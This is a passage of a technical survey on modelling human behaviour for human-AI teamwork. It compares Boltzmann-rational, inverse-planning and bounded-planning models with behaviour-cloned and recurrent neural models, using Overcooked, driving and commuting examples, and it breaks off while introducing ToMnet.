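# Structured and neural models of people in human-AI collaboration

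## What a human model does in human-AI teamwork

A human model is a function that predicts a person's actions from the situation, and sometimes also from the person's goal and past actions. Self-driving cars, household robots and software assistants all need something like it, because the best action for the machine often depends on what a person does next. Researchers mostly build human models in one of two ways. A structured model assumes a decision process, for example that the person plans toward a goal and sometimes makes mistakes, and has only a few numbers to fit. It needs little data, but fitting can't correct every error in its assumptions about people. A neural model is a large network that learns from records of human behavior which actions tend to follow which situations, without assuming a decision process. It can match almost any pattern in its data, but may predict very badly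 in situations the data doesn't cover.

In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, the roboticist Anca Dragan (2017) argues that robots need to model people rather than treat them as moving obstacles, because people react to what a robot does. For example, when a self-driving car starts to merge in front of a driver, the driver brakes. A car that ignores this reaction may wait indefinitely for a gap. Dragan therefore describes interaction as a two-player game in which each player acts on their own aims and affects what the other can achieve.

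### Policies and best responses

In the theory of such games, the state is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, such as where the players stand and what they hold. An action is a single move. The reward is a number that scores what has just happened, and in a fully cooperative game both players receive the same reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A human model is an estimate of the person's policy.

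Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, a study of an AI that helps people build houses in the game Minecraft, write the value of a pairing as

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R) ]

π_H is the human's policy and π_R is the AI's. R is the shared reward at step t, which depends on the state s_t and both players' actions, and γ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. The full version adds a hidden goal. E is the average over everything random. A best response to a given π_H is an AI policy that maximizes J.

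In practice the person's true policy isn't available, so the AI learns a best response to a model of the person instead. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) treats a human model as part of the game environment and trains the AI by trial and error. Whether the resulting policy also suits a real person depends on how the model's behavior differs from that person's.

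### Mistakes help an opponent and hurt a teammate

AI systems have beaten experts at chess, Go and poker without any model of human play. They learned by playing against copies of themselves, which is called self-play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) explains why this works. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods converge on a policy with the best worst-case result. In a balanced game, that policy does not lose on average to any opponent, so it hardly matters whether the opponent is human.

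Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show how the guarantee disappears in cooperation. In the competitive game, the AI assumes a competent opponent and picks the branch where it can count on 3 points. The opponent makes a mistake, and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI assumes a competent partner and picks the branch where the two can earn 8 together. The partner makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst possible result.

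Even partners who make no mistakes can fail if they follow different conventions, and nothing in self-play steers agents toward human ones. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that even infinite computing power would not fix this, because an agent that learned to communicate by talking to itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that taught themselves the cooperative card game Hanabi and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

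There are apparent counterexamples. Mixed teams of humans and self-trained AIs did well at the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, though Carroll and colleagues suspect that this was due to the AI's individual skill. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) provides a stronger counterexample. Language models that practiced a cooperative game with copies of themselves also improved with human partners, reaching up to 2.5 times their baseline score. This is probably because language models had already learned human conventions from human text. If so, the result is consistent with the argument that self-play can build on human conventions but cannot discover them.

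### When a better prediction is worth having

In a version of the cooperative game with a safe option, the AI can do something useful alone for a certain 4, or try a joint plan worth 8 if the person plays their part and 1 if not. If the person cooperates with probability p, the joint plan is worth 8p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 7p, on average. That beats 4 only when p is above 3/7, about 43%. An AI that assumes an ideal partner sets p to 1 and always tries the joint plan. With someone who cooperates one time in five, it averages 2.4, well below the 4 it would get by working alone.

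The threshold also determines how much a more accurate model would help. Researchers usually score human models by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action the person took. Lower scores are better. For three cases, the table shows the model's excess cross-entropy (how much worse it scores than a model with the true probability) and the average number of points lost per round because of the error.

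| True chance of cooperation | Model's estimate | Excess cross-entropy | AI's choice | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.33 | joint plan | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.02 | safe option | 0.5 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.37 | joint plan | 2.3 |

A better prediction changes the outcome only when it changes the AI's decision. The model that gives 60% to a very reliable partner predicts about as badly as the one that gives 50% to a very unreliable partner. Correcting the 60% gains nothing, because the AI would choose the joint plan anyway. In the middle case, an error that barely raises the cross-entropy lowers the score by half a point a round.

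Outside games, too, a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, describes a traveler choosing between a road with a fixed cost and one whose cost varies with conditions. The line that best fits the cost data puts the switching point at about 4 on the scale of conditions, though it is really near 1. A line that fits much worse puts it in the right place and gives nearly optimal choices. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) compares standard accuracy scores for predictors of other vehicles' paths with how well a car drives when it relies on them, and finds a substantial gap. With one of the two planning methods, larger prediction errors even went with better driving, a pattern that the paper treats as having no realistic basis. Accuracy still matters, because a model with exactly the right probabilities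 can't mislead the AI about which option is better on average. But all real models are wrong somewhere, and an average score doesn't show whether the errors fall near a point where the best choice changes.

*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) defines the value of predicting another agent as the drop in expected loss when a decision-maker uses its observations to predict that agent, compared with treating the agent's behavior as unrelated to those observations. Suppose a person cooperates 90% of the time when a kitchen is quiet and 10% when it is busy, and the two conditions are equally common. An AI that misses the connection assumes a 50% chance of cooperation, always picks the joint plan and averages 4.5 points a round. An AI that predicts from the conditions picks the joint plan only when the kitchen is quiet and averages 5.65, so prediction is worth 1.15 points a round. Xu proves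 that this value is never negative, but the proof assumes true probabilities, so it doesn't cover an AI with a wrong human model.

Observing without predicting can also do harm. In Xu's example, a car is about to change lanes when a truck in the next lane brakes. The braking opens a gap that makes the lane change look safe, but it also probably means that a vehicle hidden behind the truck is cutting in. A driver who sees the gap and doesn't predict the hidden vehicle is less safe than one who never noticed the truck and so stayed in their lane.

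### Overcooked and the human proxy

Many experiments on these questions use HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI*, a simplified, open-source version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver soups as fast as possible. In the version Carroll and colleagues introduced, a player puts three onions in a pot, waits 20 time steps for the soup to cook, moves it to a dish and carries it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. A player can move in four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them. A test game typically lasts a few hundred steps.

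The difficulty comes from the five standard floor plans, or layouts:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks keep bumping into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook easier access to different parts of the job, so they do best by dividing the work.
- Coordination Ring has a single loop, and the cooks have to agree on which way round to go.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can make and serve a soup alone.
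- Counter Circuit rewards passing onions across a counter, which is quicker than carrying them around it but less obvious.

Carroll and colleagues describe a typical failure of an AI that assumes its human partner will play optimally. The person is standing near the clean dishes and a finished soup, while the AI faces a pot that still needs an onion. The fastest plan is for the person to fetch the onion and the AI to serve the soup, but the person is clearly heading for a dish. The AI keeps going for a dish as well, so neither of them fetches the onion.

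In Overcooked, both players see the whole kitchen, so the coordination problems come from the partner and not from hidden information, as *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes. This makes the game a clean but narrow test. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study teamwork with unfamiliar partners. Almost all of them test the AI in the kitchens where it trained.

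Recruiting live participants is slow and expensive, so researchers often test first with a human proxy, a model that stands in for the person. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing each layout and split the recordings in two. They used one half to build the human model that the AI trained with and the other half to build the proxy, which the AI played with only in the test. They built both models with behavior cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded actions.

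Holding back half the data only partly keeps the test from being circular. Carroll and colleagues thought their training model was probably closer to the proxy than to any real person, since the two had the same design and learned from similar games. That similarity makes an AI trained with a cloned model look better than it would with real people. Their proxy also never learned during a game, whereas real people work out an odd partner's habits and get out of its way, so a proxy can make a self-play agent look worse than it would with a person. Recent work tends to test agents with both proxies and people. Zhang and colleagues tried their agents with cloned proxies and then with 73 people, and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports results with both.

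### Three ways to build a partner

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) sort models of people by how much structure they impose. For example, a self-driving car could use such a model when merging in front of a human driver.

With a model-free method, the car learns its policy directly. It attempts merges in simulation and keeps the behavior that earns reward, without separately predicting what the other driver will do. The advantage is that the car learns only what the task requires. However, it usually needs a great deal of practice, and the simulation still needs a driver for the other car.

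In driving, a black-box human model is a neural network that predicts what a human driver will do from the recent movements of both cars and the autonomous car's planned path. The autonomous car then searches for the path with the highest reward, given those predictions. The network has no built-in assumption that the driver has goals, so it would predict the movement of a swinging gate in the same way.

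A theory-of-mind model assumes that the driver has goals. Swamy and colleagues suppose that the driver weighs a few concerns, such as making progress, staying in lane and avoiding collisions. The autonomous car estimates the weights from driving records and predicts the driver's response by working out which action would best serve those concerns. Even if the records contain no merges, the model implies that a driver who dislikes collisions will slow down for a merging car.

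The boundaries between these categories are not firm, particularly for model-free methods. Zhang and colleagues use no human data in training. They first produce a varied set of artificial cooks by self-play in thousands of generated kitchens, then train a new agent to work with all of them. They also train that agent to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner, and they could estimate the partner's skill from the agent's internal activity. So the agent has an implicit human model of sorts, based on whichever artificial partners the designers supplied. That seems to be enough for Overcooked. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues noted that methods without human data had shown some success in simplified settings but had not matched people in large collaborative ones.

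### Capacity, and three things people confuse with it

Structured and neural human models differ mainly in capacity, which course notes from IIT Kharagpur define as a model's ability to fit a wide variety of functions. A model with too little capacity can't fit even its training data, while a model with a lot can fit chance patterns in that data and then do badly on new data.

A model's inductive bias, which is separate from its capacity, is the set of assumptions that determine what it predicts where it has no data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) distinguishes hard restrictions, which rule possibilities out, from soft preferences, which leave everything possible but favor some answers over others. A large network with a strong preference for predicting sensible, goal-directed behavior would have both high capacity and a strong inductive bias.

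Bias matters most under distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model learned from and those it meets in use. Human-AI teamwork tends to produce such shifts because the records usually show people playing with people, while the AI plays differently and leads its partner into situations that no one recorded. Some shifts do no damage, however. In Liu's example, adding 5 to the cost of the variable road under conditions where it was already the worse choice changes the data a great deal but doesn't affect the traveler's decision.

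Comparisons of human models often vary other things along with capacity, such as whether the AI knows the reward. In Overcooked it does, since everyone wants soup delivered. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft task, only the human sees the blueprint, so the assistant has to work out which of more than 10^400 possible structures the person is building. That is hard whichever kind of human model the assistant uses. The study's cloned models of the builder receive the blueprint as an input.

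Human models also differ in how much human data they use. Laidlaw and colleagues trained two networks to build houses by maximizing reward alone, with no human data, and trained others to imitate people from 18 recorded sessions with five people. All of these are neural networks, but the reward-trained ones resemble structured models because their use as human models rests on the assumption that people play close to optimally. The network only computes what optimal play would be. If a reward-trained network predicts people badly, the cause may be that assumption or the lack of human data, and knowing the network's size does little to show which.

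Finally, models differ in whether they adapt to the individual during use. Dragan describes a simple structured model that adapts by revising its estimate of what a person wants after each action. The cloned model in Carroll and colleagues' experiment had far more adjustable parameters but did not adapt to individual partners. Networks can adapt too. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a cloned model with a memory of the game so far predicted people better than one that saw only the current state, and they suggest that memory lets a single network model builders of different skill. Replanning can help even without learning anything about the person. In an online study with 234 participants that Dragan summarizes, people and a simulated robot divided a set of targets to visit between them. The robot always assumed that its partner was a perfect collaborator. Teams finished significantly faster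 when it recomputed the joint plan each time the person reached a target than when it kept its original plan.

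## Structured models of planning, noisy choice and inferred goals

The simplest structured human model has no parameters to fit. It assumes that the person knows the situation, wants a known reward and always takes the best available action. Finding that action requires planning because a step that earns nothing now may lead to a reward later. Planners therefore compute a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which is the total expected reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses mazes in which each straight step has a reward of −1 and each diagonal step −√2 until the walker reaches a goal, so an optimal planner follows a shortest path.

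An optimal planner, used as a model of people, gives every inferior action a probability of zero, so its cross-entropy becomes infinite as soon as someone takes one. It also can't explain a walk with a pointless detour, which isn't the shortest path to anywhere. Most structured models therefore keep the planner and add random error to its choices.

### From Luce's rule to Boltzmann rationality

The usual error model comes from mathematical psychology. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option o has a positive desirability v(o), and that people choose it with probability

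P(o) = v(o) / Σ v(o′)

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. Under this rule, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Someone who picks tea twice as often as coffee will still do so after the café adds juice to the menu.

Boltzmann rationality is the version in which desirability is the exponential of value times β:

P(a) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

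Economists call the same rule multinomial logit (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024, *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*). Daniel McFadden, who developed the economic version, credits the work of Luce and others in an account for Access Magazine.

The parameter β, or inverse temperature, sets how close to optimal the person's choices are. When β is zero, the person is equally likely to choose any option, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one. If one option is worth d more than another, the odds of choosing it over the other are e^(βd), so mistakes that lose more reward are less likely. The value of β depends on the units of reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

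*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route A is worth 4, route B is worth 5 because it is the shortest, and route C is worth 1. At β = 1, the exponentials of these values are about 54.6, 148.4 and 2.7, which add up to 205.7, so the predicted probability of choosing route B is 148.4 / 205.7, or 72%. The table shows how the prediction changes with β.

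| β | Route A (worth 4) | Route B (worth 5) | Route C (worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| 1 | 27% | 72% | 1% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | almost 0% |

### Single actions and whole trajectories

When a task takes many steps, a modeler can apply the rule to each action in turn, as in the formula above, or to the whole trajectory, meaning the complete sequence of states and actions. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, the trajectory version is

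P(τ) ∝ exp(β · Σ R(s_t, a_t))

where τ is the trajectory and the sum adds up the reward of every step.

The action and trajectory versions can give different predictions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine three equally good roads between two places. One road is separate from the start, while the other two share a first stretch and then split. In the action version, the two choices at the first fork are equally good, so each gets 50%. The separate road therefore gets 50%, and the two that split later get 25% each. The trajectory version gives each road a third. It can also predict one turn at a time, but it scores a turn by adding up all the paths that begin with it, so the shared stretch gets two thirds. Ziebart and colleagues prefer the trajectory version, partly because in the action version the plan with the highest reward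 may not be the most probable.

### Why repeated choices teach the model nothing

If the commuter takes route A four days in a row, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 still gives route B a 72% probability on the fifth day.

The reason is that the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. The probability of a week of commuting therefore splits into one factor per day, and for any route x on the fifth day,

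P(A, A, A, A, x) = P(A)⁴ · P(x)

To predict the fifth day from the first four, the model divides the probability of all five days by the probability of the first four, P(A)⁴. That leaves P(x), the same prediction it made before seeing any days. Laidlaw and Dragan show that, in general, once the reward is known, past actions affect the prediction only through the state they have led to. The commuter starts each morning from the same place, so the earlier days don't affect the prediction at all.

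The model treats the four days as four unrelated mistakes, which together have a probability of about 1 in 200. Refitting β to this person helps only a little. The best-fitting value is about 0.27, and at that value the model still gives route B a probability of 48% and route A only 36%. No positive β can make A more likely than B, because A is worth less. The model is misspecified because the commuter has a habit and the model has no parameter for habits. Laidlaw and Dragan call such repeated errors systematic suboptimality, and they address it by applying the exponential rule to whole policies, which links a person's choices from one day to the next.

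If the reward is unknown, the model can infer from the four days that this person likes route A best, and it will predict the fifth day well. The inference may still be wrong, and an assistant built on it would have no reason to mention that route B is shorter.

### Fitting the reward

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Ziebart and colleagues, estimates the reward from recorded behavior. The designer first chooses features that might matter to people, such as miles of highway or the number of left turns. The reward of a path is a weighted sum of its feature counts, θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …, and the method fits only the weights θ.

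Many different distributions over paths have the same average feature counts as the recorded trips, so the data alone don't determine which one to use. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which favors no path over another beyond what the averages require. That distribution is the trajectory version of Boltzmann rationality, with β absorbed into the weights. Luce proposed the same formula as a description of how people choose. The maximum-entropy argument doesn't require people to follow Luce's rule, but the quality of its result depends on the list of features.

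To fit the weights, the algorithm computes each path's probability under the current weights, uses these probabilities to calculate the average feature counts, and compares them with the averages in the data. It lowers a feature's weight if the model's paths contain that feature too often and raises it if they contain it too rarely. Suppose two routes are identical except that one includes a hard left turn, and drivers choose that route 20% of the time. With a weight of zero on hard left turns, the model predicts 50%. Fitting lowers the weight to about −1.39, which gives the observed 20%. When each action has only one possible outcome, as on a road map, this procedure can't get stuck on a poor solution. A real map has too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backward from the destination, adding up exponentiated rewards, and then forward to compute the expected number of visits to each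 road.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a map of over 300,000 road segments. They described each path with 22 counts of road types and turns, fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403. Given a trip's start and end, the trajectory version's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven. The fastest route matched 72.4%, so most of the accuracy came from assuming that drivers head efficiently for their destination, and the fitted preferences added about six points. The action version matched 77.3%, but the trajectory version typically gave the drivers' real routes almost three times as much probability as the action version did.

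### Duplicated options

The three-road example also shows a weakness in the trajectory version. Giving each road a one-third probability seems reasonable if the two roads that share a first stretch then pass through different towns. But if they differ only in which of two parallel side streets they end on, a person would probably see two options, and the action version's 50%, 25% and 25% would be more accurate.

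Luce's rule causes this problem because it gives every option its own share of the probability, however similar it is to the others. Suppose a more detailed map divides the commuter's route A into three near-identical versions, each worth 4. At β = 1, the total probability of route A rises from 27% to 52% and that of route B falls from 72% to 47%, so route A becomes the most likely choice without any change in the person.

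Robots face this constantly, as Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, point out, because any movement through space has endless slight variations. They build their repair on a model by the economist Faruk Gul and colleagues, *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, in which a person first chooses an attribute and then one of the options that have it. The resulting model, LESS, divides each trajectory's usual weight by a measure of how crowded its neighborhood is:

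P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′)

The function s measures the similarity between two trajectories. It is highest when their features are identical and decreases as the features become more different. If the three versions of route A count as identical and the other routes as completely different, each version's weight falls to a third and route A returns to 27%.

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea online with 80 people, who chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. Among those offered one good path on the left and one on the right, 47.5% went left. Another 37 people saw two more paths on the right, similar to the first. Boltzmann choice predicts that the share going left would drop to 23%, while LESS predicts no change. The observed share was 41%, with a margin of error of about 16 points because the group was so small. The study is therefore reasonable evidence against the Boltzmann prediction,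 but it can't show that LESS is exactly right. People also favored one of the three right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicted.

Crowding also distorts what a robot infers from a demonstration. A Boltzmann model gives a path with many close neighbors a low probability even if the person chose it deliberately, so the robot learns too little from that path and too much from one with few neighbors. In a further study, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for instance to keep it away from a laptop. No program can list every possible arm movement, so the researchers compared each demonstration with random samples of alternatives. For the laptop task, with samples of up to 100 alternatives, inferences from a single demonstration varied less from sample to sample under LESS than under the Boltzmann model. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations,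 the Boltzmann model was more consistent. The study had no independent measure of what each person wanted, so it could not show whether the inferences were correct. LESS also needs a list of features to judge similarity, and a poor list can lead to wrong inferences.

### Inferring goals by inverse planning

When a person's goal is hidden, the planning model can run in reverse. Inverse planning takes each possible goal, computes how probable it would make the observed actions, and combines the results by Bayes' rule:

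P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) · P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior probability of the goal, before anyone has moved. P(actions | goal) comes from a planner with Boltzmann error. The model predicts the next action by averaging its predictions for each goal, weighted by that goal's current probability.

In a symmetrical room, a person is equally likely to want a goal on the left or one on the right. A step to the left is worth 1 more if they want the left goal than if they want the right one. At β = 1, that step is e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable under the left goal, so the left goal's probability rises from 0.5 to 2.7 / 3.7, or 0.73. After a second such step, it is 0.88. Past actions are informative here, unlike in the commuting example, because the goal is unknown.

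At β = 3, a single step raises the probability to 0.95, as much as three steps would at β = 1. If the AI assumes β = 3 and the person's true β is 1, it will estimate a 5% chance of error after one step, when the actual chance is 27%. An assistant that waits for 90% confidence before helping would then act after one step when it should wait for three. If the assumed β is too low, the assistant waits longer than it needs to.

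*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used this kind of inference to predict taxi drivers' destinations from the first part of a route. Baker and colleagues asked whether people infer goals this way. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals and rated at various points how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with several models. One assumed a single fixed goal, another allowed the goal to change, and a third allowed a subgoal on the way to the final goal. A simple alternative used only the latest move and predicted whichever goal the dot had just moved toward. In a second experiment, 16 participants saw the whole path before judging what the goal had been earlier on. The table gives each model's correlation with people's ratings.

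| Model | Judging during the path | Judging afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model with a changing goal did best, but the latest-move rule came close with much less computation. The models agreed in most trials and differed most clearly in trials designed to separate them. In some of these, the dot went around a wall although a gap offered a shortcut to goal B. Its next moves fitted goals A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely, presumably because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. The latest-move rule can't account for this because it doesn't include the earlier detour.

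A low fitted β is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the person is careless or only that the model lacks the right kind of goal. In the first experiment, the changing-goal model fitted best at β = 2 and the fixed-goal model at β = 0.5, although both were fitted to the same ratings. The fixed-goal model does not allow changes of goal, so it could only account for turns and detours as noise.

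These experiments tested people as observers of a dot whose paths the researchers had designed. The high correlations show that people interpret movement roughly as an inverse planner would. They don't show that people's own actions follow Boltzmann choice, which is what matters when an AI models a teammate.

### Reasoning about the other's reasoning

A teammate's best action also depends on what they expect the AI to do. *Help or Hinder*, by Ullman, Baker and colleagues, extends inverse planning to situations in which one agent may be helping or hindering another that is trying, for example, to get up a hill. The model assumes that each agent uses a model of the others when it plans. The paper reports that this model fits people's judgments better than a simpler one based on visual cues.

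Two partners can reason about each other's reasoning indefinitely, so modelers usually cut it off at some level. Suppose two cooks in Overcooked both stand nearer to the dishes than to the onions, and they need one of each. A level-0 cook ignores the partner and takes a dish. A level-1 cook expects a level-0 partner and so fetches an onion. A level-2 cook expects the partner to fetch the onion and so takes a dish. Two cooks at the same level always go for the same item. Deeper reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee better coordination, and the AI has to estimate how deeply its partner reasons.

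The rational speech acts model applies the same idea to language. Suppose a speaker wants a listener to pick a bluish purple patch next to an ordinary purple one. A literal listener picks either patch equally often after hearing "purple" and always picks the bluish patch after hearing "blue". A level-1 speaker chooses words in proportion to how often they would lead this listener to the right patch, so they say "blue" two thirds of the time. A listener who expects such a speaker and hears "purple" picks the ordinary purple patch with 75% probability, compared with 50% for the literal listener, because a speaker who meant the bluish patch would probably have said "blue".

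*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) fitted models of this kind to 46,994 rounds of a human game in which a speaker describes one of three colors. The estimated depth of reasoning varied plausibly with skill. The weakest players behaved like purely literal speakers, while the stronger ones seemed to mix literal and deeper speech. But estimating the depth hardly improved predictions of which color the speaker meant. A purely literal model was right 83.3% of the time, a model with one level of reasoning 83.0%, and a model that estimated the depth for each skill group 84.0%. The literal model already takes all three colors as input, which leaves little for deeper reasoning to add.

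### Limited planning and imperfect memory

Boltzmann error depends only on how much worse an action is, not on how hard it is to find a better one. Jacob and colleagues describe an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when both are easy to reach. When the route to the orange star is harder to find, the agent settles for the blue one, even though the orange star is no farther away. A Boltzmann model must predict the same choice in both cases, whereas a model of an agent that can look only a few steps ahead predicts the switch.

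Jacob and colleagues instead model each person as having a planning budget, such as the number of steps they look ahead, and estimate both the budget and the reward from behavior. In their model, the budget varies from one decision to the next within a range typical of that person. The person plans until the budget runs out, then acts on the best estimate so far. Fitting the model means comparing many possible budgets, which would be slow if each needed a separate run of the planner. The researchers therefore use planners that improve their answer gradually, so one run with the largest budget also produces the answers for all smaller ones.

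They tested the method in mazes, chess and a color game. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions of the next move in the mazes and chess, and of the speaker's intended color in the color game. In the color game, the budget is the number of levels of reasoning.

| Task | Behavior from | Comparison model | Planning-budget model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | simulated agents | 20 (Boltzmann) | 44 |
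| Color game, grouped by players' skill | people | 83.9 (Boltzmann) | 84.0 |
| Color game, grouped by difficulty | people | 83.5 (Boltzmann) | 82.7 |
| Chess, grouped by players' rating | people | 43.8 (adjustable search) | 44.2 |

The only large gain came in the mazes, where the simulated agents planned exactly as the budget model assumes. With human data, the differences were small, and in one case the budget model did worse. The chess comparison also doesn't test Boltzmann rationality. Both chess models search ahead from the suggestions of a neural network trained to imitate human moves, and the comparison model adjusts how closely the search follows those suggestions. The network alone predicted 42.1% of moves, and searching ahead added only about two percentage points.

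The estimated budgets seem to measure something real, since in chess they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. Estimating them could help an assistant even if it barely improves prediction, because a person who can't see far enough ahead needs a hint, unlike a person who wants something else.

Errors can also come from memory. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a person who acts sensibly on what they remember but remembers imperfectly. Someone looking for a misplaced phone may check several unlikely rooms because they have forgotten where they last used it. The model alters the stored observations at random, computes what a person with those memories would believe, and then applies Boltzmann choice to that belief. The forgetting rate stays the same over time, so, unlike in the commuting example, the person's earlier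 mistakes help to predict later ones.

Zhu and colleagues tried this in a simulated T-shaped maze. The walker has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, remember it, and go to the matching object at the end of one of the two arms. At every step, the walker has some probability of forgetting each stored sighting of the object. With perfect memory, it looked once and went straight to the correct arm. At a 40% forgetting rate, it looked for longer before leaving, and at 70% it went back to check again. With no memory, it skipped the room and guessed.

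The inference method recovered these forgetting rates from the walker's actions. Its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps. In one run, its estimate wavered for a while between the true rate of 40% and 60%, because the two rates lead to similar behavior. The researchers then trained an assistant that could remind the walker of what it had seen or, for a larger penalty, say which way to go. The assistant rarely helped walkers with good memories, gave moderately forgetful ones more hints of both kinds, and relied more on directions for those who would forget a reminder at once.

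Every user in these tests was simulated with the same memory model that the assistant used, in a maze whose rules the assistant already knew. Zhu and colleagues say this form of memory is probably too simple for realistic users. Someone who goes back to check may be cautious rather than forgetful, and an assistant that can explain errors only by forgetting would give that person unnecessary reminders.

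## Neural models trained on human behavior

Researchers usually train neural human models by behavior cloning. They first convert recordings of people into pairs of a state and the action the person took in it. A network receives the state as a list of numbers and outputs a probability for every available action. Training goes over all the pairs many times, adjusting the network's weights slightly to make the recorded actions more probable. The loss, which training minimizes, is the same cross-entropy that researchers use to score human models.

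Suppose in one state people pressed "interact" seven times out of ten and moved up the other three. A model that gives each action 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives "interact" 90% has a loss of 0.76. The lowest possible loss, 0.61, comes from predicting 70% and 30%. With enough data, a clone therefore learns how often people take each action, mistakes included. The loss does not depend on reward, so an error that ruins the soup counts the same as a harmless one. In a Boltzmann model, by contrast, errors that lose more reward have to be rarer.

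### What went into the Overcooked clone

Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 time steps long, after removing games that ended early and pairs who scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. Each game yields one sequence of actions per player, for a total of about 36,000 steps per kitchen before the data were split between the training model and the proxy.

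The network had 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and an output for each of the six actions. It had about 8,700 adjustable weights, which is tiny for a neural network. The designers chose the inputs by hand. Most gave the position, relative to the player, of the partner, the serving counter, the dispensers, the pots at each stage of filling, and the nearest onion, dish and soup. An onion two squares to the left was therefore encoded the same way anywhere in the kitchen, which helps when data is scarce, but the network received no information about the second-nearest onion. The AI agents in the same study, which could practice without limit, received information about the whole kitchen.

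The clones sometimes repeated an action that changed nothing, such as walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position. They also trained five versions of each clone and picked one by hand, so that the proxy would score slightly higher than the training model.

Much of this model was hand-built, though people often call such models "end-to-end", but it included no assumption that cooks have goals. When paired with themselves, most of the clones scored about as well as an average person in three of the kitchens, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

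*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses this design. Its proxies learned from the same 2019 recordings and again have two layers of 64 units. The test proxies learned from five games per kitchen, but only three in Forced Coordination.

### Models with a memory

The Overcooked clone receives only the current state, so it can't tell one person from another. Suppose that 72% of commuters always take route B and 28% always take route A. A memoryless clone gives route B a 72% probability every morning, whoever is driving, much like the Boltzmann model in the earlier example. If the recordings cover several days for each commuter, a clone that also receives the previous days can learn that commuters keep to the same route, without a built-in concept of habit. After seeing someone take route A one morning, it will predict route A again.

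Recurrent networks can adapt to a person during a game by keeping a summary of the past and updating it with each new observation. The weights stay fixed after training, but the summary changes, so the model can start with a mixture of possible people and narrow it down as the game goes on. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent clone for the card game Hanabi on 101,096 two-player games from a website, over 6,000 times as many as Carroll and colleagues had for a typical kitchen. If the partner gives an unexpected hint, the clone can adjust to that partner's different convention for the rest of the game.

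### ToMnet and learned theory of mind

A network can also learn to infer what an individual wants and believes. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, a model made of three networks. A character net condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers. A mental-state net does the same for the current episode so far. A prediction net uses both summaries and the current state to predict the agent's next action, the object it will eventually take, and where it will spend its time.

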